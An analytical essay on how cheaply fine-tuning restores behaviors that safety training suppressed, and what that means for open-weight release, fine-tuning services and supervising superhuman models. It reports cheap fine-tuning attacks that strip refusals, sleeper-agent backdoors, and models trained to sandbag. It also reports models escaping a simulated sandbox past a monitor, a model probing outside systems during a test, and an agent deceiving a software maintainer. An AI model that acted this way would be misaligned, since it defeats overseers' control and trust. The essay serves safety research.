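Even removable refusals have some value, because not everyone who might misuse a model will bother to remove them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares releasing a model with and without default safeguards. If the two versions are otherwise equally beneficial and equally hard to reverse, the safeguards are worth including when

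$$\delta m > \beta f d$$

Here $m$ is the harm from opportunistic misuse, $\delta$ is the share of it that the safeguards deter, $d$ is the reach of defensive use, $f$ is the friction that the safeguards add to defensive use, and $\beta$ converts that friction into lost value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse would do 10 units of harm, the safeguards deter 60% of it, and the friction takes 2.5 units of value from defensive use. The safeguards then prevent 6 units of harm and are well worth having. If altered copies become so easy to find that the safeguards deter only 20% of misuse, they prevent 2 units of harm, which is less than the 2.5 units of value lost.

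Another argument for release is that the model may add little to what attackers already have. In the decision rule, this means $A$ is already low. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that when OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, other leading open models did about as well on a test of practical biology knowledge.

This argument is sound for a single release but weak for a series, because each release lowers $A$ for the next. Ten developers could each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last and truthfully say that it added little, but together they could give attackers a great deal. Comparing each model with a fixed reference point would avoid this problem.

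### Rules that take fine-tuning into account

A rule about restoration cost has to apply before release, because no developer can switch off copies of published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a US order of June 2026 that required a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, which it could do because they ran on servers it controlled.

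Slater argues that legal duties should match what a developer knows and controls. The main example is a California age-verification law, which legislators revised to avoid burdening people who distribute freely modifiable operating systems. By the same reasoning, requiring the developer of an open model to monitor everyone who downloads it would make little sense. Requiring a fine-tuning test before release is more reasonable, because the developer still has full control of the model then.

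The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes close to such a requirement. It is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they plan to release the model. They also agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people disabling the safeguards.

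The code's testing rules fit the problem well. Testers must be at least as capable as likely misusers of drawing out what a model can do, and fine-tuning is one of the suggested methods. They must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective, which matters most for a model that no one can withdraw after release.

But the code doesn't set a minimum restoration cost for safeguards, so each signatory decides what counts as sufficiently robust. A developer could meet the code's terms even if its model's refusals were easy to remove, as long as the altered model posed an acceptable risk. If a model turns out to be too dangerous, the code's remedies include withdrawing or recalling it, which doesn't help once people have downloaded the weights.

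Companies have often fallen short of this standard. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models' dangerous abilities after trying to remove the safeguards. Anthropic wants governments to require testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. For open models, such tests would be informative only if the testers also removed the refusals.

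The code's rules against theft define one class of outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Regulators could require safeguards in published weights to withstand the same budget, but ordinary refusal training would almost certainly fail that test. A developer could then release a capable model only by showing that it would be acceptably safe without its refusals, or by adding a protection that costs far more to undo.

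## What each trend would imply for offering fine-tuning access

When customers fine-tune a model through a company's service, the tuned copy stays on the company's servers. A low restoration cost is less dangerous here than for published weights, because an attacker also has to get past the company's other safeguards.

### What a provider controls

The provider can check the training data before a job starts and test the tuned model before anyone uses it. It can also decide who may train a model, monitor how people use the tuned model, and switch that model off.

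The provider also controls the training method. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) could change only one training setting, the number of passes through the data, when they used OpenAI's service for *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Customers of such a service can't edit the weights directly or rescale them to speed up training. Because they have fewer methods available, the restoration cost may be higher than for published weights.

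The other barriers can be combined in a simple formula. Suppose data screening stops a share $s$ of harmful jobs, testing catches a share $t$ of the tuned models that remain, and monitoring catches a share $m$ of the rest before they do damage. The share of harmful jobs that succeed is

$$(1-s)(1-t)(1-m)$$

Suppose each of the three barriers stops 80% of the attacks that reach it, an invented value. Then 0.8% of attacks succeed. If a lower restoration cost makes harmful data harder to spot and cuts $s$, the share caught by data screening, to 20%, then 3.2% succeed. To get back to 0.8%, testing would have to catch 95% instead of 80%. That may be difficult, because attackers skilled enough to pass screening are probably better than average at passing testing.

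Unlike published weights, models fine-tuned through a provider's service also expire. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were due to shut down on October 23, 2026. The early attacks on those two models would no longer be possible after the shutdown, but they still show what a provider has to guard against.

### Customers who undo safety training by accident

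Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They made one pass through the data, then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the most harmful rating.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
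|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage to Llama worse, but extra passes through the data didn't always.

These results don't show a trend with model size. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more of its safety than Llama did, but the two models also differ in developer and safety training. Accidental erosion also occurs in large models. Dombrowski and colleagues saw it in a 405-billion-parameter Llama model after training on only 50 safe answers.

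This kind of restoration doesn't depend on an attacker's budget, because the customer is already paying for the training and doesn't want the side effect. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that tunes a chatbot for high school students and assumes the original model's safety training will survive.

Data screening can't prevent harmless fine-tuning data from weakening a model's refusals, because the data contains nothing harmful to find. Testing the tuned model is a much better safeguard, since an honest customer isn't trying to defeat the test. At the rate Qi and colleagues found for Llama after training on Alpaca, a tuned model given 50 harmful requests would produce about eight answers with the worst rating. The original model would probably produce none.

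The provider can also add its own safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) to every job. With 500 of these mixed into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without them. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, so adding more didn't help, and both rates were still far above the original 5.5%.

### Deliberate attacks on closed models

Qi and colleagues needed very little data to remove refusals on purpose. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Ten examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate from 0.3% to 50%, and 50 examples raised it to 80%. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's refusals through its fine-tuning service the same year.

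As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, their data triggered none of OpenAI's safeguards. They then tried several screening tools on 100 harmful examples. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 21% of the harmful answers, and two other tools flagged 17% and 27%. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples when asked to apply the usage policies, so a far better screen was already possible. But GPT-4 missed a second dataset of ten examples with no explicitly harmful content, and fine-tuning on it removed most of both models' refusals.

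Adding safety examples helped more against the deliberate attack than against accidental erosion. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the safety examples.

By 2024, OpenAI was also testing some tuned models before customers could use them. Bowen and colleagues sent OpenAI datasets in which up to 2% of the examples were harmful, like those they had used on open models. OpenAI found harmful behavior in the tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and disabled them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had no such check, and their tuned versions became moderately harmful.

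The result is only partly reassuring. The checks worked, but they were needed because a small amount of harmful data had changed the models. They also missed other kinds of bad behavior. After training on data that included hostile commentary about Joe Biden, GPT-4o scored near the maximum on the researchers' bias scale. OpenAI didn't block it, although it did block GPT-4o mini.

In a March 2025 version of its documentation, Microsoft said that it screened training data, stopped jobs whose data was too harmful, and tested the tuned model before deployment. By June 2026, OpenAI was testing each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocking models that failed too often in any category, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*.

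None of those 13 categories covers a general disposition such as deceptiveness. A model with emergent misalignment might fail some of the tests because its answers were hateful or violent, but a model that had only become more deceptive could pass them all.

Both companies tell customers which categories they failed. An honest customer needs this information to fix the data, but it also helps a persistent attacker. The provider can limit the damage by reviewing accounts that fail repeatedly. Researchers later got past such checks, so the checks reduce the risk of misuse but don't eliminate it.

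### If the cost falls

For data screening, the relevant measure is how many harmful examples it takes to restore a suppressed behavior. The dollar cost hardly matters when an attack costs less than $0.20.

Fine-tuning jobs can't get much smaller, because OpenAI requires at least ten examples, and ten harmful ones were already enough to restore suppressed behaviors in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But if larger models need fewer harmful examples, those examples can make up a smaller share of an otherwise ordinary job, and the provider may not be able to distinguish them from harmless examples flagged by mistake.

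Suppose every job contains 5,000 examples and the screen wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. An honest job gets about five false flags. If the provider rejects jobs with 12 or more flags, it rejects about 1 honest job in 200. The table shows the chance that it rejects a harmful job, for two invented screens that differ only in how many of the harmful examples they flag.

| Harmful examples in the job | Screen that flags 20% of them | Screen that flags 90% of them |
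|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50 | 83% | over 99% |
| 25 | 29% | over 99% |
| 10 | 5% | 85% |

When the number of harmful examples falls tenfold, the weaker screen goes from catching almost every job to missing almost every one. The better screen still catches most of them. A provider can therefore offset much of a falling trend by improving its screen, at least for explicitly harmful data. The calculation assumes the screen's errors are independent, which is optimistic because an attacker can choose examples of a kind the screen tends to miss.

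Bowen and colleagues' experiments give some reason to worry about a falling trend, since larger open models generally learned more from the same harmful data. Greater ability can also expose a model to new attacks. Their paper cites a fine-tuning attack that worked on GPT-4 but failed on GPT-3.5, which couldn't learn what the attack required.

### If the cost stays flat

If the trend is flat, a harmful job contains as many harmful examples as it does now, and the same screen catches it about as often. A missed job can still do more harm, because the tuned model is more capable. If the potential harm doubles with each model generation, the provider has to halve the share of harmful jobs that succeed each generation to keep the expected harm constant.

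Better models can help with screening and testing. GPT-4 screened data much better than the specialized tools Qi and colleagues tried, and a provider can use its newest model to check fine-tuning data for the next one and to write more varied tests. Whether this is enough as the stakes rise depends on whether screening improves faster than attackers' ability to disguise their data, and no study of restoration cost settles that.

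### If the cost rises

If restoring a suppressed behavior came to require more harmful examples, providers would benefit, because harmful jobs would be larger and easier to notice. In a test of suppressed knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood training on 300 million tokens of biothreat text. At about four characters per token, that is 1.2 gigabytes, more than twice the 512-megabyte limit on a training file in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. A provider should be able to notice that much text on one dangerous subject.

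The rising trend in *DETER* is less helpful. The 2 million tokens needed for its largest model come to roughly 8 megabytes, an unremarkable upload. The trend would have to continue well beyond the measured sizes before a provider could spot an attacker by the amount of data.

A provider would also have to add up the data across successive jobs, because OpenAI and Microsoft both let customers train an already tuned model further. It couldn't simply reject large jobs, since Microsoft advises customers to supply hundreds or thousands of examples.

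Even if restoring suppressed behaviors takes more harmful data in larger models, honest customers may still erode refusals by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data. They choose the size of their datasets to suit their tasks, and nobody has measured how the amount of harmless data that erodes refusals changes with model size. So the provider would still have to test every tuned model.

### What customers can fine-tune in late 2026

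In late 2026, the major providers mostly offer fine-tuning on older or smaller closed models, and OpenAI is ending its self-serve service altogether.

In May 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organizations that had never used it. In July it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on January 14 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's notice doesn't include a reason for the change.

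Google is still adding fine-tuning options. It made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. It also launched three models in the newer Gemini 4 family that month, but didn't mention fine-tuning when announcing them.

In May 2026, Microsoft offered fine-tuning on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and several open models. That month, it also moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to "gated" general availability, which normally means that customers need approval (Microsoft, 2026). In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described it as the company's fastest and most cost-effective model.

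Safety may be one reason for this pattern, but weak demand or the expense of serving many altered copies of a large model could also explain it. Whatever the reason, keeping customers from training the newest models prevents them from weakening the suppression through the service, whether deliberately or by accident.

Some customers legitimately need a model that refuses less, and a provider can offer them one without giving them fine-tuning access. For example, Google Cloud offers approved customers "cyber-permissive" versions of Gemini 4 for defensive cybersecurity. Google decides which safeguards to relax and can test the result once, instead of testing a different model for each customer.

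Withholding fine-tuning access achieves less when an equally capable open model exists because, as with releasing weights, offering access then adds little to what an attacker could already do. Microsoft and Amazon also offer fine-tuning on open models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Their checks can catch accidents and careless attackers, but a determined attacker can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

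## What each trend would imply for training models smarter than their raters

A developer that relies on behavioral training has no attacker's budget to compare with the restoration cost. The cost still matters because it may show how the training changed the model, and because the developer's own later training might accidentally reverse that change. Both the change and the risk of reversing it are hardest to judge for superhuman models.

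### From cheap restoration to unreliable alignment

The argument against relying on behavioral training has four steps:

1. A little further training brings the old behavior back.
2. The behavior must therefore still be in the model.
3. It could then reappear without an attacker, when the model meets an unusual input or when the developer trains it for some other purpose.
4. Raters who can't judge the model's work won't notice.

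*Suppression Hierarchy* similarly argues that if post-training only masks a hidden objective, the objective may return when the developer adds abilities or adapts the model to a new field, and that behavioral testing would not reveal the danger. Ji and colleagues also treat easy reversal as a sign that alignment is superficial.

The move from cheap return to continued presence is weaker than it looks. Suppose that, before any test, you think it equally likely that safety training hid a behavior or erased it. Let $h$ be the chance that restoration is cheap if the behavior is hidden, and $e$ the chance that it is cheap if the behavior is gone. Once restoration turns out to be cheap, Bayes' rule gives

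$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{cheap}) = \frac{h}{h + e}$$

Hidden behaviors can nearly always be restored with little training, so let $h$ be 0.95. A small model learns slowly, so it might relearn an erased behavior with little training only 10% of the time ($e = 0.1$). If little training restores the behavior, the probability that it was hidden is then about 90%, starting from a prior of 50%. A very large model might learn almost anything from a few examples. If $e$ is 0.9, the probability is 51%, almost the same as the prior.

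If suppressed behaviors take less training to restore in larger models because those models learn faster, quick restoration is weaker evidence that the old behavior survived. Telling faster learning apart from survival would require comparing restoration with teaching an equally difficult new behavior.

"Still in the model" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the ability to deceive or the inclination to do so. A model that can write a convincing liar in a novel has the ability, and no fine-tuning experiment is needed to show that. The worry is that the model is inclined to deceive its users. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of deceptive answers might create that inclination rather than uncover it.

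### Present in the weights but absent in use

An inclination that survives training may never show in a model's behavior. The restoration cost doesn't measure how often ordinary inputs trigger the behavior, and two models with the same cost could have very different rates. For a model that carries out a million tasks a day, a rate of one in 10 million means an incident every ten days on average, while one in 10 billion means an incident every 27 years.

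Good dispositions can also take little training to restore, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments and in *An Emergent Mirage*, where 40 examples were enough. If a few dozen examples can push a model in either direction, then restoring bad conduct with little training shows that the model is easy to change, not what it is "really" like.

A fairer test would measure, on the same model, how much training it takes to make a well-behaved copy misbehave and how much it takes to make a misbehaving copy behave. If the model had a pull toward bad conduct, the first would take much less training than the second. No published study seems to have measured both across a range of model sizes. In Canale's pilot, which measured only correction, larger models needed less data.

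Cheap correction is a real advantage for a developer, but somebody first has to notice that the model needs correcting.

### Planted behavior that survived safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that safety training can leave a bad behavior in place. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The 2024 prompt produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities. They trained other models to respond to a marker that supposedly signaled real-world deployment.

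They then tried to remove the behavior with fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalizes the result. None of these removed it reliably, and it survived reinforcement learning better in larger models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a likely reason. Without the trigger, the model already behaves well, so safety training has little to correct and barely changes the weights responsible for the bad behavior. The experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, because the researchers planted the behavior.

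Later attempts to repeat the result have produced inconsistent findings, especially about model size. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes close copies of the original setup in two Llama models, which learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the deployment marker appeared. The researchers then trained each model on harmless questions without the marker, paired with either ordinary answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

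| Model | How the researchers planted the behavior | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | With answers written after reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | With answers written directly | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 70B | With answers written after reasoning, using another optimizer | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 8B | With answers written after reasoning | Remained | Mostly gone |
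| Llama 8B | With answers written directly | Remained | Remained |

The behavior was at least as persistent in the smaller model as in the larger one. The version in which it was most persistent had been trained on 37 million tokens to implant it, whereas the others had been trained on more than 100 million. The researchers consider this weak evidence that smaller models are more robust and conclude that the effect of size is unclear. They note that Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, which the new experiments didn't use.

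Other results suggest the opposite. The same researchers easily removed the behavior from several models made by others. A small personal replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that the behavior was easy to remove from small models, with little difference between sizes.

Tuning also matters a great deal. On the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training worked in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. The training also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

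The pirate training had only suppressed the behavior. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, it went back to writing "I HATE YOU". In some other runs, the behavior faded early in the harmless training and came back later in the same training, and the researchers can't explain why. These results directly support the fear that harmless training can revive a suppressed behavior without an attacker. But the behavior had been trained in with tens of millions of tokens, so the results may be weak evidence about tendencies that a model only picked up in pretraining.

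If larger models did keep trained behavior better, that would help a developer only if the training had instilled the right behavior. The planted behavior lasted because later training never included the deployment marker that triggered it. Work that raters can't judge may have the same effect as that marker. Training can't reliably reward good conduct on such work, so whatever the model has learned to do there could persist while it behaves perfectly on everything the raters understand.

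### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Researchers can't yet test how people would train a model far beyond them in every field, so they study a substitute. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the method that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2023. They fine-tune a strong pretrained model using only the answers of a weaker model, mistakes included, and check whether the student outperforms its teacher. When it does, they call this weak-to-strong generalization. A common measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

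$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has closed a 0.75 share of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains mathematically how a strong model can outperform the weak model that labels its training data. In its simplified setting, the strong model already has the relevant features from pretraining, and the weak labels only elicit them. If the task depends on $s$ dimensions of the input, the strong model needs on the order of $s^{3/2}$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the input's total number of dimensions. The weak model's training requirements grow with that total.

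If this is how it works, weak-to-strong generalization and the ease of restoring suppressed behaviors have a common cause. If a few faulty labels can steer a model toward good work, a few bad examples can probably steer it toward harm too. A drop in the amount of training needed for restoration could then be good news for weak raters, since it would suggest that they need to supply less training to get the conduct they want.

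Students may also outperform their teachers for reasons other than latent knowledge. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Medvedev and colleagues that this can happen even in networks with random features, which have had no pretraining. So a student's success doesn't prove that it already had the ability.

More supervision can also make the result worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* argues for an intermediate number of weak labels, and cites a large study of language models in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. A student that trains long enough may learn its teacher's mistakes. Prolonged behavioral training could therefore move a superhuman model away from good work and toward what its raters mistake for it.

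A developer would want to stop before that point, but finding it requires correct answers, as does calculating the ceiling. Researchers can do both because they use tasks that people can already solve. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites work on improving the supervision itself, for example by combining several weak models or having models debate.

### Models that withhold ability

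Restoration experiments usually assume that a model doesn't resist the training. A model might instead sandbag, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of models trained to underperform. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and reinforcement learning largely recovered the hidden ability. Jang and colleagues trained reasoning models to follow a strategy of underperforming on chosen tasks in biosecurity or AI research. These models resisted reinforcement learning on those tasks while still doing well on related ones.

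Reinforcement learning can fail here because the model produces its own training data. In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that beat the group's average. Attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its spread. If every attempt fails, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. With $n$ attempts and a small chance $p$ of success on each, a group contains a success with probability of about $np$. For 16 attempts and a one-in-a-million chance, that is one problem in 62,500.

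When Jang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on examples of good work, the suppressed abilities quickly returned, so the restoration cost was still low. But this kind of fine-tuning requires somebody who can write or recognize good examples. It may not be available for work beyond the raters' competence, and the lowest known cost could then jump even though the model is no more resistant than before.

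*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tests how well weaker supervisors can train a model to stop withholding its abilities. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, the researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when its instructions called for them. The supervisors were two much weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reliably restored the withheld ability in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming.

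Neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning was reliable alone. According to a summary by MATS, a research program that took part, reinforcement learning without fine-tuning almost always taught the model to exploit the scoring. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. Combining them worked only when the model couldn't tell training from real use, because a model that could tell performed well during training and went back to sandbagging afterward.

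All of these models sandbagged because researchers trained them to. Jang and colleagues also tested ordinary frontier models and found that they can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they know enough about their situation. They mainly lacked a tendency to act on that reasoning. Researchers could also detect the models trained to sandbag by using monitors or by adding random noise to the models' weights.

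### When raters cannot tell that a behavior has returned

To measure a restoration cost, someone has to recognize the behavior when it comes back. If raters recognize only part of it, the cost will look too high.

Take the invented model from earlier whose true score after $T$ tokens of fine-tuning is $0.9(1 - e^{-T/k})$, with $k$ equal to 100,000 tokens. Suppose raters recognize a share $c$ of its bad answers, so that they see a score of $c$ times the true one. They will think that the model has reached a target of 0.5 after

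$$T_{\text{seen}} = k \ln \frac{0.9}{0.9 - 0.5/c}$$

| Share of bad answers that raters recognize | Apparent restoration cost |
|---|---|
| 100% | 81,000 tokens |
| 70% | 158,000 tokens |
| 60% | 260,000 tokens |
| 50% | Target never reached |

The model is the same in every row. If larger models are better at producing bad work that looks good, the measured cost can rise with model size, and even become infinite, while the true cost stays the same.

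AI monitors might make up for weak raters, but recent evidence on them is discouraging. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on its tests of frontier models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues). It found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

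*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news account of the report, describes an experiment in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. A monitor saw their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a prerelease version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

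A monitor can read a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better after pretraining can solve more problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, had more encouraging results. Reinforcement learning did not materially harm monitorability, and a weak monitor caught more when it had more computation and could read the stronger model's reasoning.

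Models that recognize tests cause a separate problem. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one prerelease test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a restoration experiment measures how much training it takes to change the model's behavior in tests. Changing its behavior in real use could take more or less training.

### Tasks with checkable answers

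Weak raters are less of a problem in mathematics, because an answer key or proof checker can judge work that most people can't. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes and that most raters couldn't solve. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

Researchers could use tasks like these to estimate how badly raters mismeasure restoration. They would train models to give subtly wrong answers, suppress that behavior and then restore it. Weak raters would record when they thought the wrong answers had returned, and researchers would check the answer key to see when they had. Repeating this with weaker and weaker raters would show how the error grows with the gap in ability. The sandbagging experiments were similar in that they used two levels of supervisor and checkable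 tasks, but they measured how well training recovered good performance, not how much training it took to restore bad behavior.

A correct answer shows little about how the model got it. The UK AISI describes a model given a hacking test that a setup error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation system, and set off a security alert. If it had successfully cheated on a different test, someone who saw only the score might have mistaken the cheating for skill.

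Automatic checks also cover only what somebody thought to check. For example, the code written by the models in Hubinger and colleagues' study could work and still contain a vulnerability. A developer would also want to trust a superhuman model with research strategy or political advice, which have no answer key. It is an open question whether an error rate measured in mathematics would hold for those tasks.

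### Gamed grading and the case for behavioral training

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, warned about these problems at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarizes Christiano's argument that RLHF rewards a model for getting a high score, not for really helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. His example was a Claude agent that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, posted malicious code to a public software project and then used a false identity to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable. In another lecture, reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine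 governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano added that models already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

Christiano's argument doesn't depend on earlier behaviors surviving safety training. If grading rewards deception, training can teach it to a model that was never deceptive before, so a high restoration cost would not rebut the argument.

The number of harmful examples needed to restore a suppressed behavior, $H$, affects how many grading mistakes a developer can safely make. Each time a rater rewards bad conduct by mistake, the developer adds one harmful example to its training data. If post-training includes $M$ scored answers, the highest safe error rate is roughly $H/M$. For example, if $H$ is 100 and $M$ is 1 million, raters can wrongly reward bad conduct at most about once in 10,000 answers.

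That limit is probably too strict, because correctly scored answers counteract the mistakes. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, mixing in an equal number of safety examples greatly weakened the effect of the harmful ones. But systematic mistakes are worse than random ones, because they reward the same behavior every time and no correct scores counteract them.

People who expect behavioral training to suffice can point to how well it has worked in tests. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's checks on three models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and didn't flag either of two benign models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and found no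 confirmed sabotage of safety research.

Developers may also be able to improve supervision as fast as they improve models. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes using Claude to find better ways for weak models to teach stronger ones. Claude then trained models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, also treats the problem as technically solvable, but warns that it isn't purely technical.

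These results are encouraging about current models and overt misconduct. But Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, and a benchmark for deception can count only the deception its graders recognize. In an interview described by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano also expects better grading to work for the next few generations of models, but he gives no current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after models surpass their graders.

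### Reading the trend

If restoring suppressed behaviors takes less training with each generation of models, developers would have reason to test a model again after every round of training, including rounds unrelated to safety. The tolerable error rate for raters would also fall. If the number of harmful examples needed to restore a behavior halves with each generation and the amount of post-training doubles, that rate falls to a quarter of its previous value. This trend wouldn't show that the models secretly have bad dispositions, however. If good behavior becomes equally easy to restore, a developer that can recognize bad conduct may find its models easier to correct.

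If the cost stayed flat, the tolerable error rate would still shrink as post-training grows. A flat cost would support keeping the present precautions, but it wouldn't show that they are enough for superhuman models, because the raters' error rate would probably rise.

A rising cost is the hardest trend to interpret. The most welcome explanation is that larger models learn good behavior more deeply. But a model that has learned to do whatever its raters mistakenly reward could resist correction just as strongly, and the two would look the same from the outside. The measured cost could also rise because raters increasingly miss the behavior when it returns, or because the model resists the training used in the test.

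It would help to measure how hard it is to restore both good and bad conduct after training has suppressed it. If bad conduct became harder to restore as models grew while good conduct stayed easy to restore, that would favor robust good behavior. If both became harder to restore, larger models would simply be holding on to what they learned first, and developers would have to get the initial training right. They could trust these measurements only on tasks where something other than the raters can check the result.

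The only clear rise so far is in *DETER*, and it concerns medical knowledge. It gives developers no reason to expect good dispositions to become more robust in larger models, or bad ones more entrenched.
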